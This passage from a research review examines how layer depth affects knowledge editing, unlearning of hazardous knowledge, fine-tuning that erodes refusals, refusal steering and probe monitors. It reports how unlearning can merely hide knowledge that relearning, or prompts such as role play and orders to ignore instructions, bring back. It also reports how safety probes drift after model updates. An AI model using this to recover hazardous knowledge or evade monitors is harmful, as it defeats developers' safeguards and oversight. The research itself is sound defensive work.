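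| GPT-2 XL | 85.4% | 98.5% | 59.2% | 81.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0% | 95.4% | 76.9% | 88.0% |

In LLaMA2-7B, choosing the layer hardly affected success on the original question but raised success on paraphrases by almost nine points. The baseline averages only three random layers, so one very bad layer could lower it considerably. Editing the chosen layers also disturbed unrelated answers slightly more in GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B. The score measures how training would affect each layer rather than where the model recalls the fact, so the result supports choosing layers carefully more than it supports causal tracing.

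*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits to a version of Gemma3 that also processes images succeeded about equally often in the last three layers (94.8%) and in layers chosen by causal tracing (95.2%). The traced layers scored higher on a finer test of whether the edits carried over to related questions (75.0% compared with 70.9%), but slightly worse on a finer test of side effects (17.4% compared with 19.8%, where higher is better).

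Datta and colleagues' results also suggest that, instead of tracing, the hospital could choose a layer by trying each one on a small sample of its own edits. In LLaMA2-7B, choosing the best layer separately for each fact gave a success rate of 96.9% on one dataset, while using one fixed layer gave 96.7%. In GPT-2 XL, a layer chosen using a tenth of the facts usually worked nearly as well on the rest as a layer chosen using the rest directly. The hospital's test would need to include reworded and multiple-choice questions, and questions about related facts such as the first choice for tonic-clonic seizures, because an edit to almost any layer can pass a test that repeats the edit's wording.

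## At what depth does unlearning remove knowledge?

Unlearning aims to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, without replacing it, whereas a model edit replaces one fact with another. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to want unlearning, because anyone who downloads the weights can disable refusals and output filters.

Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which is text covering the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which covers what the model should keep. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. For hazardous knowledge, researchers usually have no such model for comparison, so they test whether the unlearned model does no better than guessing on the target knowledge, keeps its other abilities, and doesn't regain what it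 lost after a little further training.

The standard test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity have four options each, so the ideal score after unlearning is 25%, the same as random guessing. A much lower score would mean that the model either recognises the right answer and avoids it or has stopped giving valid answers. Studies usually test other abilities with MMLU. Neither benchmark by itself measures how easily the model relearns the removed knowledge, and several studies of depth don't test this.

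### How representation misdirection works

Many later methods build on representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which came out together with WMDP in 2024. It trains the model to reduce an error with two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{forget}}\lVert h_\ell(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\lVert h_\ell(x)-h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x)$ is the same vector in an untouched copy of the model, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. The forget term moves activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless vector. The retain term keeps activations for ordinary text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

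Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the random direction is (0, 1), $c = 6$ and $\alpha = 50$. A token of hazardous text with activation (3, 1) has a forget error of $3^2 + (1-6)^2 = 34$. Moving the activation to (1, 5) reduces the error to 2, a drop of 32. If the same weight change shifts the activation of a token of ordinary text by 0.5, the retain term adds $50 \times 0.5^2 = 12.5$, so the total loss still falls. A shift of 1 would add 50, and the total loss would rise.

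The researcher must choose which layer's activations to measure and which layers to train. Only weights at or before layer $\ell$ can affect $h_\ell$, so RMU leaves all later weights unchanged. Suppose a block at layer 20 holds a fact about a pathogen. RMU at layer 7 can stop the model from stating the fact by scrambling the vector that reaches layer 20, while the fact stays in the weights. As with editing, RMU can work well at a layer that doesn't store the knowledge.

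### Changing layer 2 or layer 30

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, applied RMU to single layers of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on exam questions in seven languages, then tried to remove high-school chemistry, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping history and law. They used only English, Spanish and Portuguese text for the unlearning, and tested whether the effect carried over to German, French, Hindi and Italian.

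These are average scores:

| Layer changed | Relative depth | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, three languages used | History and law, four unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9% | 69.3% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.0% | 47.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 13% | 1.1% | 61.7% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 28% | 1.3% | 65.3% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 50% | 0.0% | 67.3% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 94% | 74.0% | 69.3% | 51.5% |

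Unlearning at layer 2 removed chemistry knowledge in every language, but it also removed almost everything else in the four unseen languages. Accuracy on history and law in Italian fell from 62% to 0%. This is probably because the retain term protected ordinary text only in English, Spanish and Portuguese. At layer 2, a German sentence is still represented very differently from its English translation, so the retain term didn't constrain the German activations. By layer 9, the languages share much more of their representation, so protecting history in English also protects it in German.

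Li and colleagues used this idea to choose the layer. They ran translations of the same text through the model, used CKA to measure how similarly the activations were arranged for each pair of languages, and measured how strongly the activations clustered by language. Layers 8–23 had above-average similarity and little clustering by language. For RMU they picked layer 9, the earliest layer at which similarity peaked, although layer 16 did better on every average in the table. The clustering rule also uses a tolerance that they set separately for each model, so it narrows the choice of layers but doesn't fully determine it.

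The result held in Llama when the unlearning was in German, French and Italian instead. Chemistry again fell to about 1% in all seven languages, and history and law stayed at 54%. The evidence from other models is weaker. In Qwen-2.5-7B, unlearning at the chosen layer left chemistry at 15.8% and the other subjects at 13.3%. BLOOM-7b1 scored only 6.4% on history and law after unlearning at its chosen layer and 6.0% after unlearning at a shallow one, so there was little ability for a good choice of layer to preserve.

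The failure at layer 30 is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues argue that earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge, so changing a late layer can't erase it. But if training had moved the chemistry activations to a random vector one or two layers before the output, the model could hardly have kept answering chemistry questions. Its history and law scores were also identical to the original ones in every language, so training may have changed almost nothing. SimNPO, which directly lowers the probability of the right answers, also removed little at layer 30, leaving chemistry at 68.9%. A poor setting for RMU may therefore not be the whole explanation.

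Results with SimNPO also weaken the case against unlearning at early layers. When Li and colleagues applied it to an early layer, chemistry fell to 0.7%, while history and law stayed at 55.3%, about three points below the result at layer 9. The collapse in unseen languages therefore depends on the method as well as the depth.

The chemistry scores don't show that the knowledge is gone either. They are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers on that subject. Li and colleagues cite a logit lens result as evidence of real removal: the probability of the right English answer at intermediate layers fell from 29.4% to 1.5%. But the logit lens reads activations, which RMU scrambles. Li and colleagues trained only one layer, so whatever chemistry knowledge the other layers' weights held is still there.

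### Other ways to choose a layer

Fang and colleagues chose layers by causal tracing, restricted to MLP blocks. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, 2025) tried suppressing SAE features at six layers and kept the layer where accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell most. To make image-processing models forget facts about particular people, Ko, Jang and colleagues (*Where Identity Lives*, 2026) traced which MLP blocks link a face to those facts.

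| Study | Model | Preferred layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 9 or 16 of 32 | 28% or 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| Li and colleagues | BLOOM-7b1 | 5 of 30 | 17% |
| Fang and colleagues | 32-layer models such as Zephyr-7B | 4–9 | 13–28% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Ko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7–12 of 32 | 22–38% |

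Most of these layers are closer to the input than a simple reading of the middle-layer claim would suggest. But RMU and similar methods usually change early layers for a practical reason, which is that an early change can disrupt the computation in all later layers.

The result for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B is the weakest in the table. Wang and colleagues chose the layer only by how far the cybersecurity score dropped, which would also happen if the intervention damaged the whole model. In their own results, suppressing a single cybersecurity feature strongly enough to bring the WMDP score down to 27.1% also cut MMLU from 56.8% to 25.1%, the level of random guessing, and school mathematics from 43.8% to zero. Layer 3 may be where steering breaks the model most easily.

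Their final, gentler method uses the SAE to find directions related and unrelated to cybersecurity, then trains early weights to move the model's activations on hazardous text towards the unrelated directions. It brought the WMDP score to 23.9%, compared with 27.1% for RMU, and left MMLU at 55.6%. Both WMDP scores are close to what guessing would produce, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which method removed more knowledge.

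Fang and colleagues tested their choice of layers more directly by applying the same method at different layers. It worked well at layers 6–9, which their rule selected, and at other layers between 4 and 9, but failed to remove the target knowledge at layers 12–15 and 21–24. They ran the tracing on 1,000 general factual statements rather than hazardous text, and report that the pattern was similar across datasets. If so, the model recalls facts about dangerous biology in the same layers as other facts.

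Unlearning failed at layers 12–15, which conflicts with its success at layer 16 in Llama. One difference is that KUDA trains only the last matrix of each MLP block, the one that ROME edits, and allows only changes that keep the matrix's output for ordinary text about the same. Such a limited change may need to be made in earlier layers to have enough effect. Another difference is that Li and colleagues removed knowledge they had only just trained into the model, which may be easier to disturb than knowledge from pretraining.

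KUDA and RMU performed almost equally on WMDP in Zephyr-7B. In Qwen3-8B, KUDA lowered WMDP biology accuracy to 28.4%, compared with 36.5% for RMU, and kept MMLU accuracy at 68.9%, compared with 60.0% for RMU. The two methods also differ in their training objective and in the restriction on the weights, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of layers alone.

Ko and colleagues separated where a model uses knowledge from where it stores it. Like Nief and colleagues, they copied weights between models, in this case from a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on profiles of people into the original. Copying only the MLP weights produced 79% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights produced 58%. The gain per layer was largest at layers 8–15, which overlap the range found for faces by causal tracing.

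The peak for the same facts came earlier, at layers 0–5, when the question gave the person's name instead of a picture. So the best depth for unlearning could depend on how a user asks. A developer who removed only the link from the face to the facts might leave the link from the name intact.

### Toxicity follows a different pattern

Unlearning can also target a behaviour. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared dangerous knowledge with toxic language in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An objective like RMU's reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They got reductions of 6–24% by training a probe for toxicity at each of nine layers, spread over early, middle and late depths, and penalising activations that pointed along the probe's direction $w_\ell$:

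$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_\ell (h_\ell(x)\cdot w_\ell)^2$$

Changing several layers was necessary partly because the direction for toxicity changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Changing one or two layers of that model had little effect, while changing three or more often worked, especially if they included middle and late layers.

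Atil and colleagues suggest that the best layers vary by model. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared different sets of layers only in Llama. In the other models, they tracked the training error at each layer. It fell fairly steadily throughout Mistral-7B, rose sharply in the late layers of Olmo3-7B, and reached very high values in some late layers of Qwen2.5-7B. A large error shows that the toxic direction was hard to train at that layer, but it doesn't show that another set of layers would work better.

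In their tests on dangerous knowledge, RMU left a combined score for forgetting and retention almost unchanged in three of the four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. But Fang and colleagues used RMU on the same Llama model and lowered its biology score from 59.6% to 30.0%. So when one attempt at a given depth fails, the settings may be the cause.

### Hiding an answer and removing knowledge

An unlearned model may give wrong answers because the knowledge has been removed or because something prevents the model from using it. Rephrasing the questions can reveal the second case. Wang and colleagues rewrote the WMDP cybersecurity questions as hypothetical scenarios, role play, short stories and orders to ignore earlier instructions. With a cybersecurity feature suppressed, the model scored 29.9% on the original questions and between 33% and 42% on the rewritten ones. Suppressing a feature doesn't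 change the weights, so the knowledge was still in the model.

Further training is a more demanding test. Researchers train the model on one part of the forgotten material and test it on another, because a model trained on the whole forget set could simply learn the facts again. If the facts are unrelated, such as which sports different athletes play, the model can't infer the second part from the first. Recovery on the second part then means that the information was still in the model.

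Guo and colleagues used this test to compare edits to the MLP blocks that look up an athlete's sport with edits to components chosen by causal tracing. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after edits to the lookup blocks, and as much as 63% after edits based on causal tracing.

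This is the best evidence that choosing the right depth can make unlearning last, but it comes from a narrow test. The forget sets contained 16 or 64 athletes and only three sports, so a model that remembered nothing about an athlete would still guess the sport correctly about a third of the time. The same test was uninformative on the other tasks. When the edit covered every athlete in one sport, the facts were no longer independent, and relearning was easy whichever layers were edited. On a broader set of facts, none of the edited models relearned much.

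Guo and colleagues tested edits guided by causal tracing restricted to MLP blocks, which KUDA also uses. These edits were among those after which the model recovered the most knowledge. KUDA uses a different training objective, so it may prevent recovery better. Fang and colleagues tested it against prompts designed to recover knowledge, attempts to detect the original training text, and storage of the weights at lower precision, but none of these tests involves further training.

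### Why a little training can restore a lot

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such recoveries happen because unlearning often adds a single inhibitor that suppresses everything in the forget set. Training on any part of the set would then remove the inhibitor and restore the rest. RMU fits this description closely because it pushes the model's activations on all hazardous text towards the same vector at the same layer.

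They tested the idea on a small classifier that had to forget two groups of points, A and B. Unlearning lowered its accuracy on A from 100% to 2%, but retraining on B alone brought it back to 93%. They then did the unlearning in stages, first removing A while protecting B, then removing both. This time, retraining on B raised accuracy on A only to 30%. The first stage forces the model to suppress A without disturbing B, so later training on B is less likely to undo that suppression.

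The barrier worked in only one direction, since retraining on A still restored B to 96%. The same asymmetry appeared when the method was used with RMU on Zephyr-7B, so an attacker with the right part of the data could still recover the rest. "Layered" refers to these stages, not to the layers of the network, and the experiments don't compare depths.

Retraining on plain text about the unlearned subject recovered more knowledge than retraining on multiple-choice questions, by an average of five percentage points with RMU. A test that retrains only on multiple-choice questions can therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains.

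### Moving knowledge into experts that a developer can delete

If hazardous knowledge shares its weights with everything else, one option is to move it before removing it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried this with mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every mixture-of-experts layer, so it doesn't depend on finding the right depth. It works in four steps:

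1. For each expert $i$, they measure how much more often the router selects it for hazardous text than for general text, $\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$. An expert chosen for 12% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general ones scores 0.09. They copy the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer and weaken the originals.
2. They continue training. Hazardous text can update only the copies, and general text can update only the original experts. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and general tokens elsewhere.
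3. They delete the copies.
4. They apply RMU to a few early layers to suppress what remains.

The scores below are for WMDP biology. Fine-tuning here means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which Jin and colleagues removed the life-science material.

| Version | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
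| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the experts in place, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The fine-tuning results for RMU alone are the clearest evidence that it hides knowledge. Qwen3.5's score rose from 41.6% to 78.8% after training on data that taught it almost no biology, so the biology must still have been in the weights.

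Deleting the experts removed some of the knowledge for good, but less than the name "relocation" suggests. Without RMU, the stripped models still scored between 63% and 70%, so much of the knowledge had stayed in the original experts or in parts that REX never trains, such as attention. The new experts also hold a lot of it, since putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. The model apparently had the same knowledge in more than one place. Hochman and colleagues similarly found backup routes for single facts.

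Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row of the table, where REX has a large lead over all the unlearning methods they tested. In that row, a developer fine-tunes the complete model and deletes the experts just before release. The router sends related tokens to the experts during fine-tuning, so deleting them also removes whatever they relearned. When someone downloads a stripped model and fine-tunes it, those experts are no longer there to absorb what it relearns. The row above is closer to that situation, and there the scores rose back to between 56% and 65%, even though the data were harmless. An attacker who fine-tuned the model on texts about dangerous biology would probably recover more.

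The results were better for cybersecurity. After fine-tuning and deletion, the three models scored between 27.3% and 34.0%, though they had started lower, at 51–59%. Other abilities declined only slightly, mostly in subjects related to the deleted knowledge. For biology, ten related MMLU subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in the overall score, so a hospital would notice the loss more than most users would.

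### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also filter hazardous documents out of the pretraining data. This doesn't require knowing where a model stores knowledge, because no layer learns the hazardous material in the first place. Filtering directly produces the kind of model that unlearning is meant to approximate. Further training on harmless data can't bring back knowledge the model never had, so an attacker would have to teach it the missing material.

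Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, so it can't repair a model that already exists. The filter will miss some hazardous documents and discard some useful ones, such as papers on vaccines. Filtering also produces only the restricted model, whereas REX also gives the developer a full version for vetted researchers. Jin and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers confine chosen knowledge to removable weights during pretraining, but this also requires training from scratch.

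A model can still learn about documents that were left out of its training data. One of the benchmarks Fang and colleagues used has questions about the Harry Potter books. A model that had never trained on the benchmark's excerpts from the books scored 28.9, compared with 58.8 for a version that had. The first model presumably learned what it knew from other text about the series. Dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology in the same way, so a developer who wanted a model to score near chance on questions about the dangerous part might have to filter out much of the ordinary part too.

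## How does depth affect efforts to keep a fine-tuned model safe?

If a model still has hazardous knowledge, its safety depends largely on refusing harmful requests, which it learns to do in safety training. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call this a critical failure mode because most well-meaning developers probably don't know they are deploying a less safe model. If refusals depended on a few known layers, a hospital fine-tuning a model could leave those layers unchanged and train the rest.

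### How harmless data weaken refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The examples contained no harmful content and no refusals. Another model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of harmful requests:

| Training | Examples | Unsafe answers | MMLU |
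|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training all the weights on 100 examples made the model answer most harmful requests. It also lowered the MMLU score by almost 14 points, and after 5,000 examples the score was close to what guessing would give, so a developer would probably notice the damage and discard the model. Training with LoRA on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because unsafe answers rose to 44.8% while MMLU fell by only three points. The same LoRA training affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less, raising its unsafe answers from 7.3% to 9.1%.

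Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer connects them to a refusal. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero. This fits their account, since ten examples could hardly teach a model what counts as harmful. Another explanation is that a few of the training examples push the weights in the opposite direction from safety training. But when they trained Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure of this, unsafe answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

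Other studies found less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models on mathematics, science and reading comprehension. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. The automated judge was unreliable and rated many meaningless one-character answers as unsafe. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that the effects of safety training on tool-using agents survived later training for helpfulness.

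Specialist models can also reliably refuse ordinary harmful requests but still give unsafe answers in their own field. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. All three refused every request in a standard set of 100, but the medical version gave unsafe answers to 28.8% of harmful medical requests. The study doesn't report how often the original chat model gave unsafe answers to those requests, so fine-tuning may have caused only part of the problem.

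### Where models recognise harm and where they refuse

Two findings from 2024 shaped later work on this question. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. To find candidates for it, they subtracted a layer's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones:

$$r_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

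In the same year, Li, Yao and colleagues identified a block of "safety layers" that distinguish malicious requests from normal ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these were layers 6–12 of 32.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, separated recognising harm from refusing. Their linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.976 in models with safety training, and 0.907 to 0.944 in their base models. Most of the ability to recognise harm therefore comes from pretraining. Some of it is just vocabulary, since a classifier based on word counts scored about 0.84.

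They then fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each, which almost eliminated refusals. To find where the damage mattered, they copied the original model's activations into the damaged model at one layer, for every token of the prompt and the answer. The table gives the first layer at which this restored at least half of the refusals that copying at the last layer could restore:

| Model | Layer | Relative depth |
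|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 of 48 | 65% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 39 of 48 | 81% |

In most of these models, the later layers could still produce a refusal if they received the right activations from the middle layers. This agrees with the 2024 account that much of the relevant computation happens in the middle layers, but the depth varies more between models than the term "safety layers" suggests.

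Guo and colleagues instead place the failure in the final layers. Copying the original model's last-layer activation into the fine-tuned model, at the point where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original's preference for refusing. Like other patches near the output, this one is weak evidence, because it would work wherever the damage began. Copies at earlier layers had less effect, but they replaced the activation at only one token, so later layers could still use the altered activations at all the others.

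Their logit lens results are more informative. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and further. The two responses may therefore compete in the late layers, even if part of the change starts in earlier layers.

Chhabra and colleagues found evidence of such an earlier change in the medical version of Llama 2. On harmful prompts, layer 13's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than in the original model, which has 32 layers. Almost none of this loss came from layer 13's own weights, so it must have come from altered activations from earlier layers.

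### Do refusals and domain knowledge share layers?

Refusal and domain knowledge probably overlap in depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying activations at layer 17 restored refusals, and Nepal and colleagues found that layers 15 and 18 were critical for mathematics. But two abilities can use the same layer without using the same neurons or directions, just as two domains can share an expert in a mixture-of-experts model.

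Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. Directions in the weights that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. They conclude that defences that rely on isolating a safety subspace face fundamental limits.

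A targeted change can still affect refusals much more than domain knowledge. When Chhabra and colleagues strengthened the refusal direction at layer 13 of the medical Llama model, the model's scores on two medical tests did not change. These tests measure general medical performance, so they could fail to detect damage to knowledge of a narrow topic such as overdoses, where medical knowledge and refusals are most likely to overlap. A better test would be to remove one layer at a time from a medical model and measure both its refusals and its answers to harmless questions on the same topics.

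### Freezing layers during fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to freeze the layers that seem to support refusals and train only the others. When Li, Yao and colleagues froze their safety layers and fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, they largely preserved refusals. Liu and colleagues found that freezing critical layers also limited backdoors.

Lee and colleagues tested a stronger version by freezing every layer up to the depth at which copied activations had restored refusals. After training on 100 harmful examples, all six models still refused almost nothing. The activations at that depth were identical to the original model's, but the later layers had learned to answer anyway. In Llama, the depth at which copying restored refusals moved from layer 15 in the earlier copying experiment to layer 27 or 28.

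Freezing layers helped when the data contained only a few harmful examples. When 5% of the examples were harmful, Llama with its first 18 layers frozen still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8–14%. Freezing may therefore protect a hospital's model if a few harmful examples get into its data by accident, but a larger share can still remove most refusals.

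How much freezing layers hinders fine-tuning depends on what the model needs to learn. Freezing the first 18 layers of Llama rules out training the second fifth of its layers, which Zhao and colleagues' best settings for mathematics all included. It would also make new facts harder to learn, since Ramnauth and Scassellati found that training only late layers worked much less well for facts than training every layer. It would probably interfere much less with learning a new answer format.

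Another option is to limit how far training can change the activations involved in refusals, without freezing whole layers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) does this and reports much better safety than ordinary LoRA after fine-tuning on GSM8K. In a separate test with harmful training data, RefusalGuard left the model worse at useful tasks than ordinary LoRA did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.5% on GSM8K with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with LoRA.

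### Steering a model towards refusal

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. With the refusal direction $r$, scaled to length 1, the change at the chosen layer is

$$h' = h + \beta r$$

A fixed $\beta$ pushes every request towards refusal, including harmless ones. SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues propose, makes the push depend on the request. It changes the weights of one layer so that, for each block's output $o$,

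$$o' = o + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi o)\,r$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that lies along directions common in harmful prompts. With $\alpha = 0.07$, an output whose filtered component along $r$ is 10 gains another 0.7, while one whose component is 1 gains 0.07. SPECTRA needs no further training, and the direction $r$ comes from the original chat model.

To choose a layer, Chhabra and colleagues tested how strongly the direction from each layer controlled refusals. They excluded the last 20% of layers to avoid interfering with the output step, so their results can't show whether late layers would have worked. Fine-tuning usually moved the best layer towards the input:

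| Fine-tuned model | Best layer, before and after fine-tuning | Unsafe answers in its field, before and after SPECTRA | Domain test, before and after SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 14 → 13 | 28.8% → 11.6% | 41.7% → 41.7% |
| Llama 2, law | 14 → 12 | 17.0% → 6.5% | 65.2% → 63.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 14 → 12 | 8.5% → 7.1% | 66.7% → 70.0% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 31 → 21 | 20.0% → 5.4% | 52.5% → 52.5% |
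| Gemma 2, finance | 31 → 31 | 71.8% → 7.0% | 68.0% → 66.7% |

The improvement was large for both Gemma models but amounted to two of 142 prompts for the financial version of Llama. Domain scores changed little and did not always fall.

Chhabra and colleagues also tested whether a steering vector still works after domain fine-tuning. In the medical Llama model, they compared the original model's direction with a new one taken from the fine-tuned model, using a simpler version of the method without $\Pi$. On the most demanding test, the original direction at layer 13 reduced unsafe answers from 31% to 4%, while the new direction at the same layer reduced them only to 25%. The original direction was less effective at layer 14, where it had been found, and left 20% of answers unsafe. The original vector still worked, but the best layer to apply it had shifted by one. One model isn't enough to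 establish a general rule, so developers should test neighbouring layers after fine-tuning.

Unnecessary refusals are the main drawback of steering. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, SPECTRA raised the refusal rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Adding a fixed vector raised it by 94 points, and an existing method that steers only when it detects a harmful request raised it by 62 points. Increases that large suggest the other two methods were poorly tuned for these models. The ordinary instructions also came from Alpaca, the dataset Chhabra and colleagues had used for harmless examples when they calculated the direction. The test doesn't show whether the model still answers a doctor who asks what dose of valproate is toxic, which a hospital would want to know.

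The layer where a property is easiest to read may be a poor place to steer. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at one layer where probes were close to their best accuracy, and the output didn't change. The effect appeared at that layer but faded over the next few, apparently because later layers corrected it. Steering a range of layers did change the output.

### Monitoring with probes

A developer can leave the model unchanged and use a probe to flag harmful requests. This has no direct effect on medical performance, although false alarms may block legitimate questions. Developers usually choose the layer where the probe best separates harmful from harmless prompts in held-out data. After fine-tuning, they have to decide whether they can keep using the old probe.

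Three studies trained probes on one version of a model and applied them unchanged to later versions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested chat models and models distilled from a reasoning model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined public model releases. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compared fine-tuning with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision.

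| Study | Depth of the probes | Change to the model | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | 53–83% | Distillation or chat training | −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim | 38–64% | New versions and post-training steps | At most 0.006 either way |
| Duan | 14–92% | LoRA | Median of −0.037 |

Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17–35° in later model versions. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weights, so much of this rotation may not have affected the score.

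Duan found more serious losses. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests after LoRA training, compared with about 2% after quantization. Probes for private information failed most often, and those for refusals failed least often. The studies may disagree partly because they read the activations differently. Duan used only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged all the tokens of the prompt or user message. An average may be less sensitive to a change in how the model prepares its first word.

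None of these studies found a depth at which probes are safe from fine-tuning. LoRA weakened Duan's probes at most depths, and LoRA on a quantized model harmed them most around the middle layers. Tsatsos found rotation at every layer.

A probe can fail in practice even if its AUROC stays stable, because AUROC measures only how the probe ranks prompts. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, and a developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that the probe flags 1% of them. If fine-tuning raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

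Shire and Kim found an even larger shift at layer 12 of Mistral-7B. Between the base model and its chat version, the probe's false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. After a later update to the chat model, the probe's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target. When a probe's ranking gets worse, Duan's repair can help. It uses unlabelled prompts to map the new model's activations back to the old model's, and it worked in all 111 cases that needed it.

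The type of fine-tuning also matters. After 25 steps of LoRA training, the false alarm rate at the worst layer of Shire and Kim's Mistral model was 1.6 times its target if the training used general instructions, and 21 times if it used safety data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that training on refusals made ordinary probes unreliable. Probes that used each activation's similarity to a set of reference prompts remained more reliable. A hospital that repaired its model's refusals with extra safety examples might therefore need to recalibrate its monitor.

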